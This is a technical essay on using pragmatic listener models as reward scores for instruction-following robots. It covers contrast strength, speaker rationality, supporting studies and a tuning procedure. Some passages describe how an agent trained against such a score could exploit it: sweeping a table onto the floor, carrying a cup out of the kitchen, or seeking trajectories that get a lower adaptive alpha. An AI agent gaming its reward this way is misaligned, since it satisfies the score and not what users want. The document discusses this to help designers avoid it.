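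The inferential likelihood is the probability that a model gives to the nine correct goals when it knows the instructions. Only "a cup" leaves any doubt. With equal priors, the first model splits evenly between the cups, so it gives the three users who said "a cup" a combined probability of (1/2)³ = 0.125. The second model gives red 2/3 and blue 1/3, and scores 1/3 × (2/3)² = 0.148. It predicts worse and infers better. (The paper prints the last exponent as 3, a slip that would reverse the result.)

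The reversal in this example comes from the prior. Six of the nine users want red, but both models start from equal odds, and the second model's error about wording happens to compensate for this. With priors of 1/3 for blue and 2/3 for red, the first model scores 0.148 and the second 0.128. A correct prior doesn't always remove the problem, though, because a model can predict badly when it has the wrong estimate of how often people say "please", which has no effect on what it infers about cups.

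The same error can occur when choosing the rationality α. The value that best predicts users' wording need not be the one that best recovers what they meant, especially if the designer has assumed that all trajectories are equally likely. If she can find out what a sample of users meant, she can choose the α that lets the listener recover those meanings best. A value chosen this way may be correcting for a bad prior, so she should recheck it whenever the tasks change.

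### Instructions and descriptions

In *How to talk so AI will learn*, pragmatic listeners beat the literal one even when they made wrong assumptions about the speaker. Ninety-nine participants acted as guides for tourists picking mushrooms. A mushroom's value depended on its colour and texture. For each tourist, the guide could give an instruction, such as "take the spotted green mushroom", or a description, such as "spotted is +1". Some tourists visited only the patch the guide could see, while others went on to one or three unknown patches.

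Pragmatic listening gains 0.42 on instructions and loses 0.07 on the 1,569 descriptions. The kind of sentence matters so much because these figures are averages over all the patches a tourist might meet. A literal listener follows an instruction if the mushroom it names is in the patch, and otherwise picks at random. A pragmatic listener infers which values of colour and texture would have made that mushroom worth recommending, and can use this in any patch.

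A description already contains general information, so a literal listener has less to gain from reasoning about the speaker. The pragmatic model also assumed that guides would say whatever led to good choices, true or not, so it treated +2 as a possible meaning of "spotted is +1". But the participants almost always told the truth. The loss on descriptions is therefore an example of the error Milli and Dragan warn about, which is drawing a strong inference from a wrong model of the speaker.

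The model also has to work out how far ahead the guide is thinking. If the tourist will make H choices, the guide values a message at:

(1/H) × reward in this patch + (1 − 1/H) × average reward in future patches

Guides with a short horizon tend to give instructions, and guides with a long one tend to give descriptions. The listener considers several values of the horizon H and weights each by how likely a guide with that horizon is to send the message it received. After an instruction, it therefore gives more weight to short horizons and draws cautious conclusions about other patches.

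| Listener | Mean future reward |
|---|---|
| Literal | 0.79 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 1 | 0.83 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 4 | 0.91 |
| Pragmatic, knows the true H | 0.93 |
| Pragmatic, infers H | 0.94 |

Inferring the horizon worked slightly better than knowing it, because participants didn't follow the model exactly. The researchers set the speaker's rationality to 3 because that value earned the most reward on these same messages, so the best scores are slightly inflated. But the listener that inferred the horizon scored at least 0.85 at every rationality value from 1 to 10.

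### When the speaker's level is unknown

The two studies compare the literal approach with different alternatives, and they also mean different things by "literal". Milli and Dragan's literal robot has a model of the human and responds to that model as well as possible. A literal listener in the Rational Speech Act framework has no model of the speaker, so the last line of the proof need not hold for it.

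The kitchen with two cups and a sink shows the difference. The table gives the average log-probability that each listener assigns to the trajectory the user had in mind, with all three trajectories equally likely. Higher is better:

| Listener | User picks any true instruction at random | User picks informatively (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Literal listener | −0.86 | −0.78 |
| Assumes a random choice among true instructions | −0.79 | −0.66 |
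| Pragmatic listener (α = 1) | −0.81 | −0.65 |

The literal listener does worst with both users because it ignores that even a user who picks her instruction at random says "pick up a cup" more often when she wants the blue one. It would be right about "pick up a cup" only if users said it equally often for all three trajectories.

People behave as if they take this into account, at least when the list is short. In *Listeners Adapt to Speakers' Pragmatic Competence*, Naszádi, Mayn and colleagues had 96 people play a reference game with one speaker who chose informative messages and another who chose true messages at random. Listeners mostly picked the pragmatic answer to ambiguous messages from both speakers, but over time they became more confident with the informative speaker and less confident with the random one. The pragmatic answer was still a sensible choice with the random speaker,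 because it was correct in two thirds of that speaker's ambiguous trials.

A listener can also represent its doubt directly. Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2025), in *Beliefs About the Speaker’s Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation*, propose a listener who believes with probability q that the speaker always picks the most informative message, and otherwise that she picks a true one at random. For "pick up a cup" in the kitchen, this listener's beliefs would be:

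| Belief that the user is informative (q) | Blue cup | Red cup | Red cup in the sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A little doubt keeps the contrast from ruling out permitted behaviour entirely. But even at q = 0, the blue cup is still twice as likely as the red one. To protect the thirsty user, the designer has to add a third kind of speaker, who says "a cup" whichever cup the robot will bring.

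Other evidence about mismatched speakers is indirect. In *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels*, Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz (2024) paired simulated listeners with simulated speakers. With the more explicit speaker, the literal listener was right 85.5% of the time and the pragmatic one 85.6%, so pragmatic reasoning did no harm. But that speaker chose words to inform a literal listener, which makes it pedagogic in Milli and Dragan's terms. The study never paired a pragmatic listener with a speaker that ignores its audience.

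A literal reading may also be unsuitable when the speaker is unreliable. *A model of rational interlocutors* reviews experiments in which people heard sentences such as "the mother gave the candle the daughter". When the speaker had a strong foreign accent, they were more likely to assume that she had left out "to", relying less on her literal words and more on their own expectations. A reward that did the same would give more weight to what users usually want, which neither a literal score nor a stronger contrast does.

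To estimate the speaker's level from feedback, the model must attribute errors correctly. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, the language models detected that one speaker was harder to follow but attributed this to her leaving out more details, although both speakers left out details equally often. A reward model that made this mistake might rely less on every short instruction, including those from users whose meaning is clear.

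### Scoring an agent's own trajectory

The theorem covers any game with a shared payoff, so in principle it applies to a reward model. The user corresponds to the human, her instruction to the demonstration, and the designer's choice of score to the robot's policy. The payoff is how much the user likes what the agent does after training.

With this payoff, the best response to a user is the score that produces the best agent, which may not be the one that infers her intentions most accurately. A pragmatic score can be accurate on ordinary trajectories and still give its highest reward to a robot that carries the cup out of the kitchen. The first line of the proof then fails, and the pragmatic score can do worse than the literal one even with a pragmatic user. The literal score can fail under optimisation in the same way, for example if it rewards a robot for just having a cup in view. So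 the theorem doesn't establish which score is safer to optimise against. Neither of the studies with human participants trained an agent against its listener's score.

The gain of 0.42 is also a poor guide to rewards, because it came from applying an instruction to patches where the recommended mushroom might be missing. A reward model usually scores the task given in the instruction, where a literal listener already knows which mushroom to take. The result is more relevant to an agent that has to apply a user's preferences to new tasks.

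The right amount of contrast depends on where the instruction came from, even when the words are identical. The writer may not have been addressing the reward model or even the agent. If a programmer generated "pick up the cup" from a template, she didn't choose it over "pick up the red cup", so the unsaid alternatives carry no information. They may carry a lot if a user typed the instruction while looking at a red cup and another cup.

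A scorer can also model what people usually mention without assuming that they are teaching. Ying and colleagues did this in their gem-fetching world, where the observer is in a similar position to a reward model. They treated the human and the robot as a single mind with one plan, and assumed that the human mentions the important steps the robot has to carry out, such as handing over a key. Their model closely matched human observers, but they did not compare it with a pedagogic model, so we don't know whether a pedagogic model would have done better.

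How much harm a too-literal score does also depends on how the agent chooses between trajectories with equal scores. For "pick up a cup", a literal score rates the sink trajectory as equally good, but reaching the sink takes extra work. With a small penalty for effort, the agent would pick up the nearest cup and stop, which suits the thirsty user better than a detour to the blue one. The penalty doesn't help when the unwanted behaviour is also the easiest. A robot told to clear the table could get a high literal score by sweeping everything onto the floor, so contrasting the instruction with "knock everything off the table" would be worth some risk in that case.

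## How have practitioners chosen these settings?

Some researchers have left these settings at their defaults. Others have searched for the value that scores best on labelled examples, fitted a value to people's choices, compared the reward with human labels of what happened, or let the strength vary with each input. These methods optimise different things, so they can lead to different strengths for the same reward.

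### What each method optimises

Choosing the contrast strength by searching on labelled pairs of instructions and videos tends to favour stronger contrast, because each example has one correct answer and everything else counts as wrong, including behaviour the user would have accepted. If an example pairs "pick up a cup" with a video of an agent picking up the blue cup, a reward must rank picking up the red cup lower to get full marks.

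Human labels of states support the opposite choice. If a labeler marks both cups as a success, the designer has a reason to score them equally. But agreement with labels is a poor predictor of what an agent will learn, as the kneeling robot showed.

Fitting the setting to people's choices finds the value that best predicts what speakers say, which may not be the value that best recovers what they mean. Using a default makes papers easier to compare, but the value isn't optimised for anything.

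| System | Setting | Value | How the researchers chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin, Chen and colleagues, captions | λ | 0.67 to 0.99 | Tuned separately for each test |
| Logeswaran and colleagues, household plans | λ | 0.5 | Best of three values |
| Monroe and colleagues, pragmatic listener for colours | α and w | 0.544 and 1.15 | Grid search on held-out examples |
| Fried, Hu and colleagues, navigation | w | 0.95 | Best on validation routes |
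| Andreas and Klein, scene captions | w | 0.98 | People's ratings of accuracy and fluency |
| Franke and Degen, speakers | α | 2.5 | Fit to people's choices |
| *How to talk so AI will learn* | α | 3 | Reward earned on the same messages |
| Kneeling robot and related tasks | w | 0 in the main results | Checked against human labels and some trained agents |

### Leaving rationality at 1

Two recent studies with language models set α to 1 and focus on other parts of the model. One of them, *(RSA)²* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues, 2025), aims for a listener that understands irony. The standard pragmatic listener can't do this, because it gives no probability to a meaning that the words literally rule out. *(RSA)²* therefore adds the speaker's rhetorical strategy, such as sincerity or irony, to the model. Its listener interprets the sentence under each strategy, then averages the results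 according to how likely each strategy is.

They tested it on 50 short scenarios, half of them ironic, each with four possible meanings. One language model supplied the listener's probabilities and another wrote 50 alternative sentences per scenario. The table gives the average probability of the correct meaning. The top left figure comes from prompting the language model directly.

| Treatment of strategy | Literal listener | Pragmatic listener, α = 1 | Pragmatic listener, equal priors on meanings |
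|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Averaged by probability | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Most likely strategy only | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.51 |

Pragmatic reasoning beat direct prompting, but the best result came from a literal listener that first classified the speaker as ironic or sincere. On sincere scenarios, however, this listener did worse than direct prompting, giving the correct meaning 0.77 compared with 0.95, because the model often inferred irony where there was none.

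The last column shows that most of the pragmatic listener's success came from the prior on meanings. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues attribute this to the alternatives, which were mostly paraphrases of the correct meaning and so took probability away from the sentence the speaker said.

Raising α would probably make this worse. Suppose the sentence scores 0.70 for fit with the correct meaning and 0.25 for fit with a wrong one, while each of 30 paraphrases scores 0.95 and 0.02. With equal priors, the pragmatic listener's odds in favour of the wrong meaning are 12 to 1 at α = 1 and about 100 to 1 at α = 4. A reward would have the same problem if its designer generated the alternatives by prompting a model to describe the agent's successful trajectory.

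When the researchers used a fixed list of sentences, the pragmatic listener was closer than the literal one to human interpretations of remarks about the weather (an average distance of 0.123 against 0.165), but slightly further from them for remarks about prices (0.047 against 0.044). The weather comparison gave the pragmatic listener an advantage, because the team had trained the model's account of irony through that listener with α already at 1.

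The other study, *On the Same Wavelength?*, assumed α = 1, equal priors and equal costs. Its listeners guessed a target between 0 and 100 from a clue, such as "early winter" for 70 on a scale from hot to cold. Across 13 language models, adding pragmatic reasoning did not significantly improve the listener's accuracy over prompting alone. Replacing a model's alternatives with those of a stronger or weaker model made little difference. The researchers suspect that the models' guesses were already so concentrated on a few values that rescaling them had little effect. Models that reasoned in writing often considered alternative clues without being told to.

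Pragmatic reasoning helped more when the model had to give the clue. The next table shows the average distance between the listener's guess and the target for clues chosen by Qwen3 32B and clues written by people. Lower is better.

| Listener | Direct prompt | Direct prompt with pragmatic step | Written reasoning | Written reasoning with pragmatic step | Human clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 14.4 | 7.7 | 12.3 | 6.8 | 9.9 |
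| Llama3 70B | 15.2 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 8.6 | 8.5 |
| People | 15.5 | 11.9 | 14.2 | 11.6 | 9.0 |

The pragmatic step cut the error of direct prompting by 6.7 points when Qwen was the listener, but by only 3.6 points when people were. It made Qwen's clues better than human ones for Qwen, but human clues were still the best for people. Qwen had picked each clue from 32 candidates by predicting how it would interpret the clue itself, so some of the apparent gain came from suiting that one listener. Training an agent against a reward model involves much stronger selection than picking from 32 candidates.

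Scoring a trajectory is closer to the listener's task, where pragmatic reasoning added little. But neither study tested a range of α, so their results don't show that 1 is a good value or that a different one would have failed.

An experiment in *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models* (2025) also suggests that the prior deserves attention first. A prompt that led models through the whole pragmatic calculation brought their readings of exaggerated and rounded numbers closer to people's. A prompt that covered only the priors helped more, while one that covered only the speaker's goals produced less agreement with people than the full prompt.

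### Fitting the value to speakers

To fit α, a designer shows speakers a trajectory, records what they say, and finds the value that makes those choices most probable. Suppose that users who want the red cup say "pick up the red cup" four times as often as "pick up a cup". The kitchen model predicts a ratio of 1.5^α, so α is about 3.4.

This calculation assumes that users only want to be informative. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, fitted a richer model to language models that had to tell someone what they thought of, say, her cake. The true opinion ranged from one to five stars, and the options were eight phrases such as "not amazing". The speaker's rule was:

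S(phrase | opinion) ∝ exp(α · [a · informativeness + b · kindness + c · self-presentation])

Self-presentation is the value the speaker places on seeming informative or kind. The team started with no preference among values of α and the weights a, b and c, then updated on how often the model chose each phrase. On held-out data, the fitted values gave an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly chosen values, which are a fairly weak baseline.

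The model multiplies informativeness by α times a, where a is the weight the speaker gives to being informative. If a speaker gives informativeness only half the weight, a model that leaves out her other aims will tend to fit too low an α. The fitted α also depends on what the speakers were trying to do. When Murthy and colleagues told language models to be informative or kind, the fitted weights moved in the expected directions, and by more than they do in people. An α fitted to annotators told to be precise may therefore be too high for a user who is busy cooking.

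### Letting the strength adapt

A fixed strength can be too weak for one input and too strong for another. Wang and Demberg (2024), in *RSA-Control*, address this in text generation, where they steer a language model towards a quality such as politeness. At each token, the system multiplies the language model's usual probability by a modelled listener's belief that the text is polite, raised to the power α. The value of α changes from token to token:

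α = α₀ + α₁ · (r_c / r_a)

The designer sets the minimum strength α₀ and the range α₁. The system first tries the minimum strength and computes two ratios. The ratio r_c is the fraction of the language model's own probability that the favoured tokens keep under that control, and r_a is the factor by which the control raises the listener's belief. With α₀ and α₁ both at 10, tokens that lose half their usual probability (r_c = 0.5) and double the listener's belief (r_a = 2) give α = 12.5. If the control changes neither the tokens' probability nor the listener's belief, α = 20.

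On prompts chosen to provoke offensive text, a range of 10 to 20 reduced GPT2-large's average rate across six kinds of toxicity from 22.2% to 10.3%, and a range of 15 to 25 reduced it to 8.8%. Both ranges made the text less fluent. Perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, rose from 27.5 to 38.6 and 42.5 respectively. The adaptive version balanced toxicity and fluency better than fixed values between 10 and 20 in three of the four sizes of GPT-2, but not in the largest.

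Wang and Demberg also tested depth, with α fixed. They found that two rounds at α = 5 gave a toxicity rate of 26.3%, close to the 23.0% from one round at α = 20, and concluded that extra rounds act much like a higher α. In that test, however, raising α did less damage to fluency than adding a round, with a perplexity of 42.7 against 50.7.

A later method, *ECO Decoding* (Shin, Kim and Ko, 2025), adapts the strength to each model's uncertainty. It steers dialogue by multiplying a language model's probabilities by those of a classifier that recognises, for example, a happy reply. It first raises each model's probabilities to the power 1 + 1/(1 + entropy), which gives the more certain model more influence, and also multiplies the classifier's exponent by a fixed λ. Because the system always picks the top-scoring token, only the ratio of the exponents matters. The effective strength therefore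 stays between half and twice λ, and the designer still has to tune λ.

This improved control over emotion by 1.1 to 4.1 percentage points for all three steering methods tested, with little change in fluency. But Shin and colleagues tried only one of the methods on larger models, and its gain shrank from 2.9 points with a small model to 0.2 with Llama 2 7B.

Adapting the contrast strength to each trajectory carries an extra risk when the score is used as a reward, because rewards are compared across trajectories. Suppose the score is the log fit plus α times the log of the instruction's share. One trajectory has −0.2 and −0.5 for these two parts, and another has −0.4 and −0.7. The first is better on both parts, so it scores higher at any fixed α. But if the system chooses α = 3 for the first and α = 1 for the second, the totals are −1.7 and −1.1, and the worse trajectory scores higher. An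 agent could then raise its reward by finding trajectories that are given a lower α. Setting α once for each instruction avoids this, though nobody in these studies tried it on a reward.

### Asking whether the task was completed

A designer can also change the question used to compute the literal score, which may leave less for the contrast to correct. Chen and colleagues report that a completion question, answered "True" or "False", worked better than the likelihood of the whole instruction, but they give no figures for the difference. They suspect the likelihood did worse because an apple in view makes the word "apple" likely. If so, the completion question avoids the problem without any contrast, because the model no longer has to predict "apple".

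The completion question also resembles tasks that language models do relatively well. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) found that many models were better at judging whether language was pragmatically appropriate than at producing appropriate language. Answering "True" is closer to judging, while scoring an instruction word by word is closer to producing it. The study used text, so its result may not hold for robot videos.

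To check that their score depended on the instruction, Chen and colleagues scored videos of 20 tasks against all 20 instructions. They applied Sinkhorn scaling so that every row and column of the score matrix summed to one, then averaged the diagonal entries, where each video is paired with its own instruction. The table below shows this average and how well each system detected success, measured as the chance that a successful attempt scores higher than a failed one.

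| Scorer | Average share on the diagonal | Success detection |
|---|---|---|
| Completion question, Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.420 | 0.939 |
| Completion question, Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.376 | 0.965 |
| Robometer-4B, trained on robot data | 0.149 | 0.930 |
| Chance | 0.05 | 0.5 |

The smaller Qwen model was better at matching videos to instructions and the larger one at detecting success, so a designer may pick a different model depending on which test they use. The team gave the two completion questions equal weight in the success score, another default it did not tune.

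The diagonal share shows that the scores contain information about the instruction, but the scaling itself adds contrast. In the kitchen, repeated scaling turns even the literal listener's table into a perfect diagonal. An agent trained on the raw score would not get this added contrast.

The raw scores avoid this problem. They averaged −1.68 for the right instruction and −5.04 for a wrong one, so "True" was typically about 29 times as likely with the right instruction. Its typical probability with the right instruction was still only 0.19, so a threshold of 0.5 would have rejected many correct pairs. The wrong instructions came from other tasks, so near misses remain untested.

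Asking directly whether the instruction was completed therefore probably reduces the need for contrast to cancel errors about what is in view. But it doesn't account for preferences the user left unstated. A robot that picks up the red cup and puts it in the sink has completed "pick up a cup", so the correct answer is still "True". If a user would object to the extra step, the designer needs to add a contrast with the sink instruction or mention the unwanted step in the question.

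### A tuning procedure

The evidence supports some steps of a tuning procedure better than others:

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Start from a completion question | Tested on robot videos |
| Score every trajectory against every instruction | Tested on robot videos, with instructions from other tasks |
| Include near misses | Tested for training reward models, not for choosing a contrast |
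| Include acceptable variants and exaggerated behaviour | Inference |
| Sweep the strength | Tested on captions, plans and navigation, not on contrasts between instructions in agent training |
| Choose by the order of trajectories within each instruction | Inference |
| Train briefly and check again | Inference |

Practitioners need to choose the prompt format before any other setting, because a contrast strength tuned with one format may be wrong for another. When Chen and colleagues wrapped the same question in a chat format, the correlation between Qwen3-VL-8B's score and the order of events in successful videos fell from 0.95 to 0.50.

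A language model can draft the list of instructions. Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026), in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning*, found that language models were good at proposing alternatives for pragmatic models, and were better at judging intuitive questions than formal or theoretical measures. A designer could therefore ask a model for instructions that someone might confuse with g, then ask whether each one is true of each trajectory. Asking it to rate how informative an instruction is would be riskier. People should check a sample of the answers, and instructions that mean the same thing need to be merged.

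For each instruction, the trajectories should include several ways of doing the task that users accept, attempts that fall just short or go too far, and at least one with movements exaggerated to make the goal obvious. For "pick up a cup", with a red cup and a blue cup on the table, these could be lifting either cup, touching one without lifting it, putting one in the sink, and swinging wide around the red cup to reach the blue one. People who would give such instructions then say which trajectories they prefer and which they consider equally good.

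The designer then scores the whole table at several strengths, starting with the literal score. Comparing trajectories within each instruction matters because some instructions score higher than others whatever the agent does. Checking the worst instruction as well as the average also helps, since a strength that suits most instructions can still penalise permitted behaviour in one.

In the kitchen example, the score that subtracts the trajectory's prior puts the blue cup ahead of the red one by 0.92 × λ, and the red cup ahead of the sink by 0.79 × λ. Suppose users don't care about colour but dislike the sink, so the designer wants the cups' scores to differ by at most 0.5 and the red cup to beat the sink by at least 0.3. Any λ between about 0.38 and 0.54 satisfies both conditions.

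If the cups may differ by at most 0.2, no λ works, because the first condition requires a value below 0.22. The problem is then the list of alternatives. Removing "pick up the red cup" from it makes the cups tie, and any λ above about 0.22 keeps the sink far enough behind. When several values of λ order the trajectories equally well, the smallest is the natural choice, because errors in the estimated prior grow with λ.

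The last step is to train an agent briefly at the chosen strength and at one value on either side, then have people label a sample of what the new agents do. The designer adds these trajectories to the table and repeats the sweep. The best strength may have changed, because the agents will have found behaviour that the first table didn't contain. The Wavelength clues are a small example of this. Picking the best of 32 candidates was enough to make the improvement estimated by Qwen's score nearly twice the improvement measured with human listeners.
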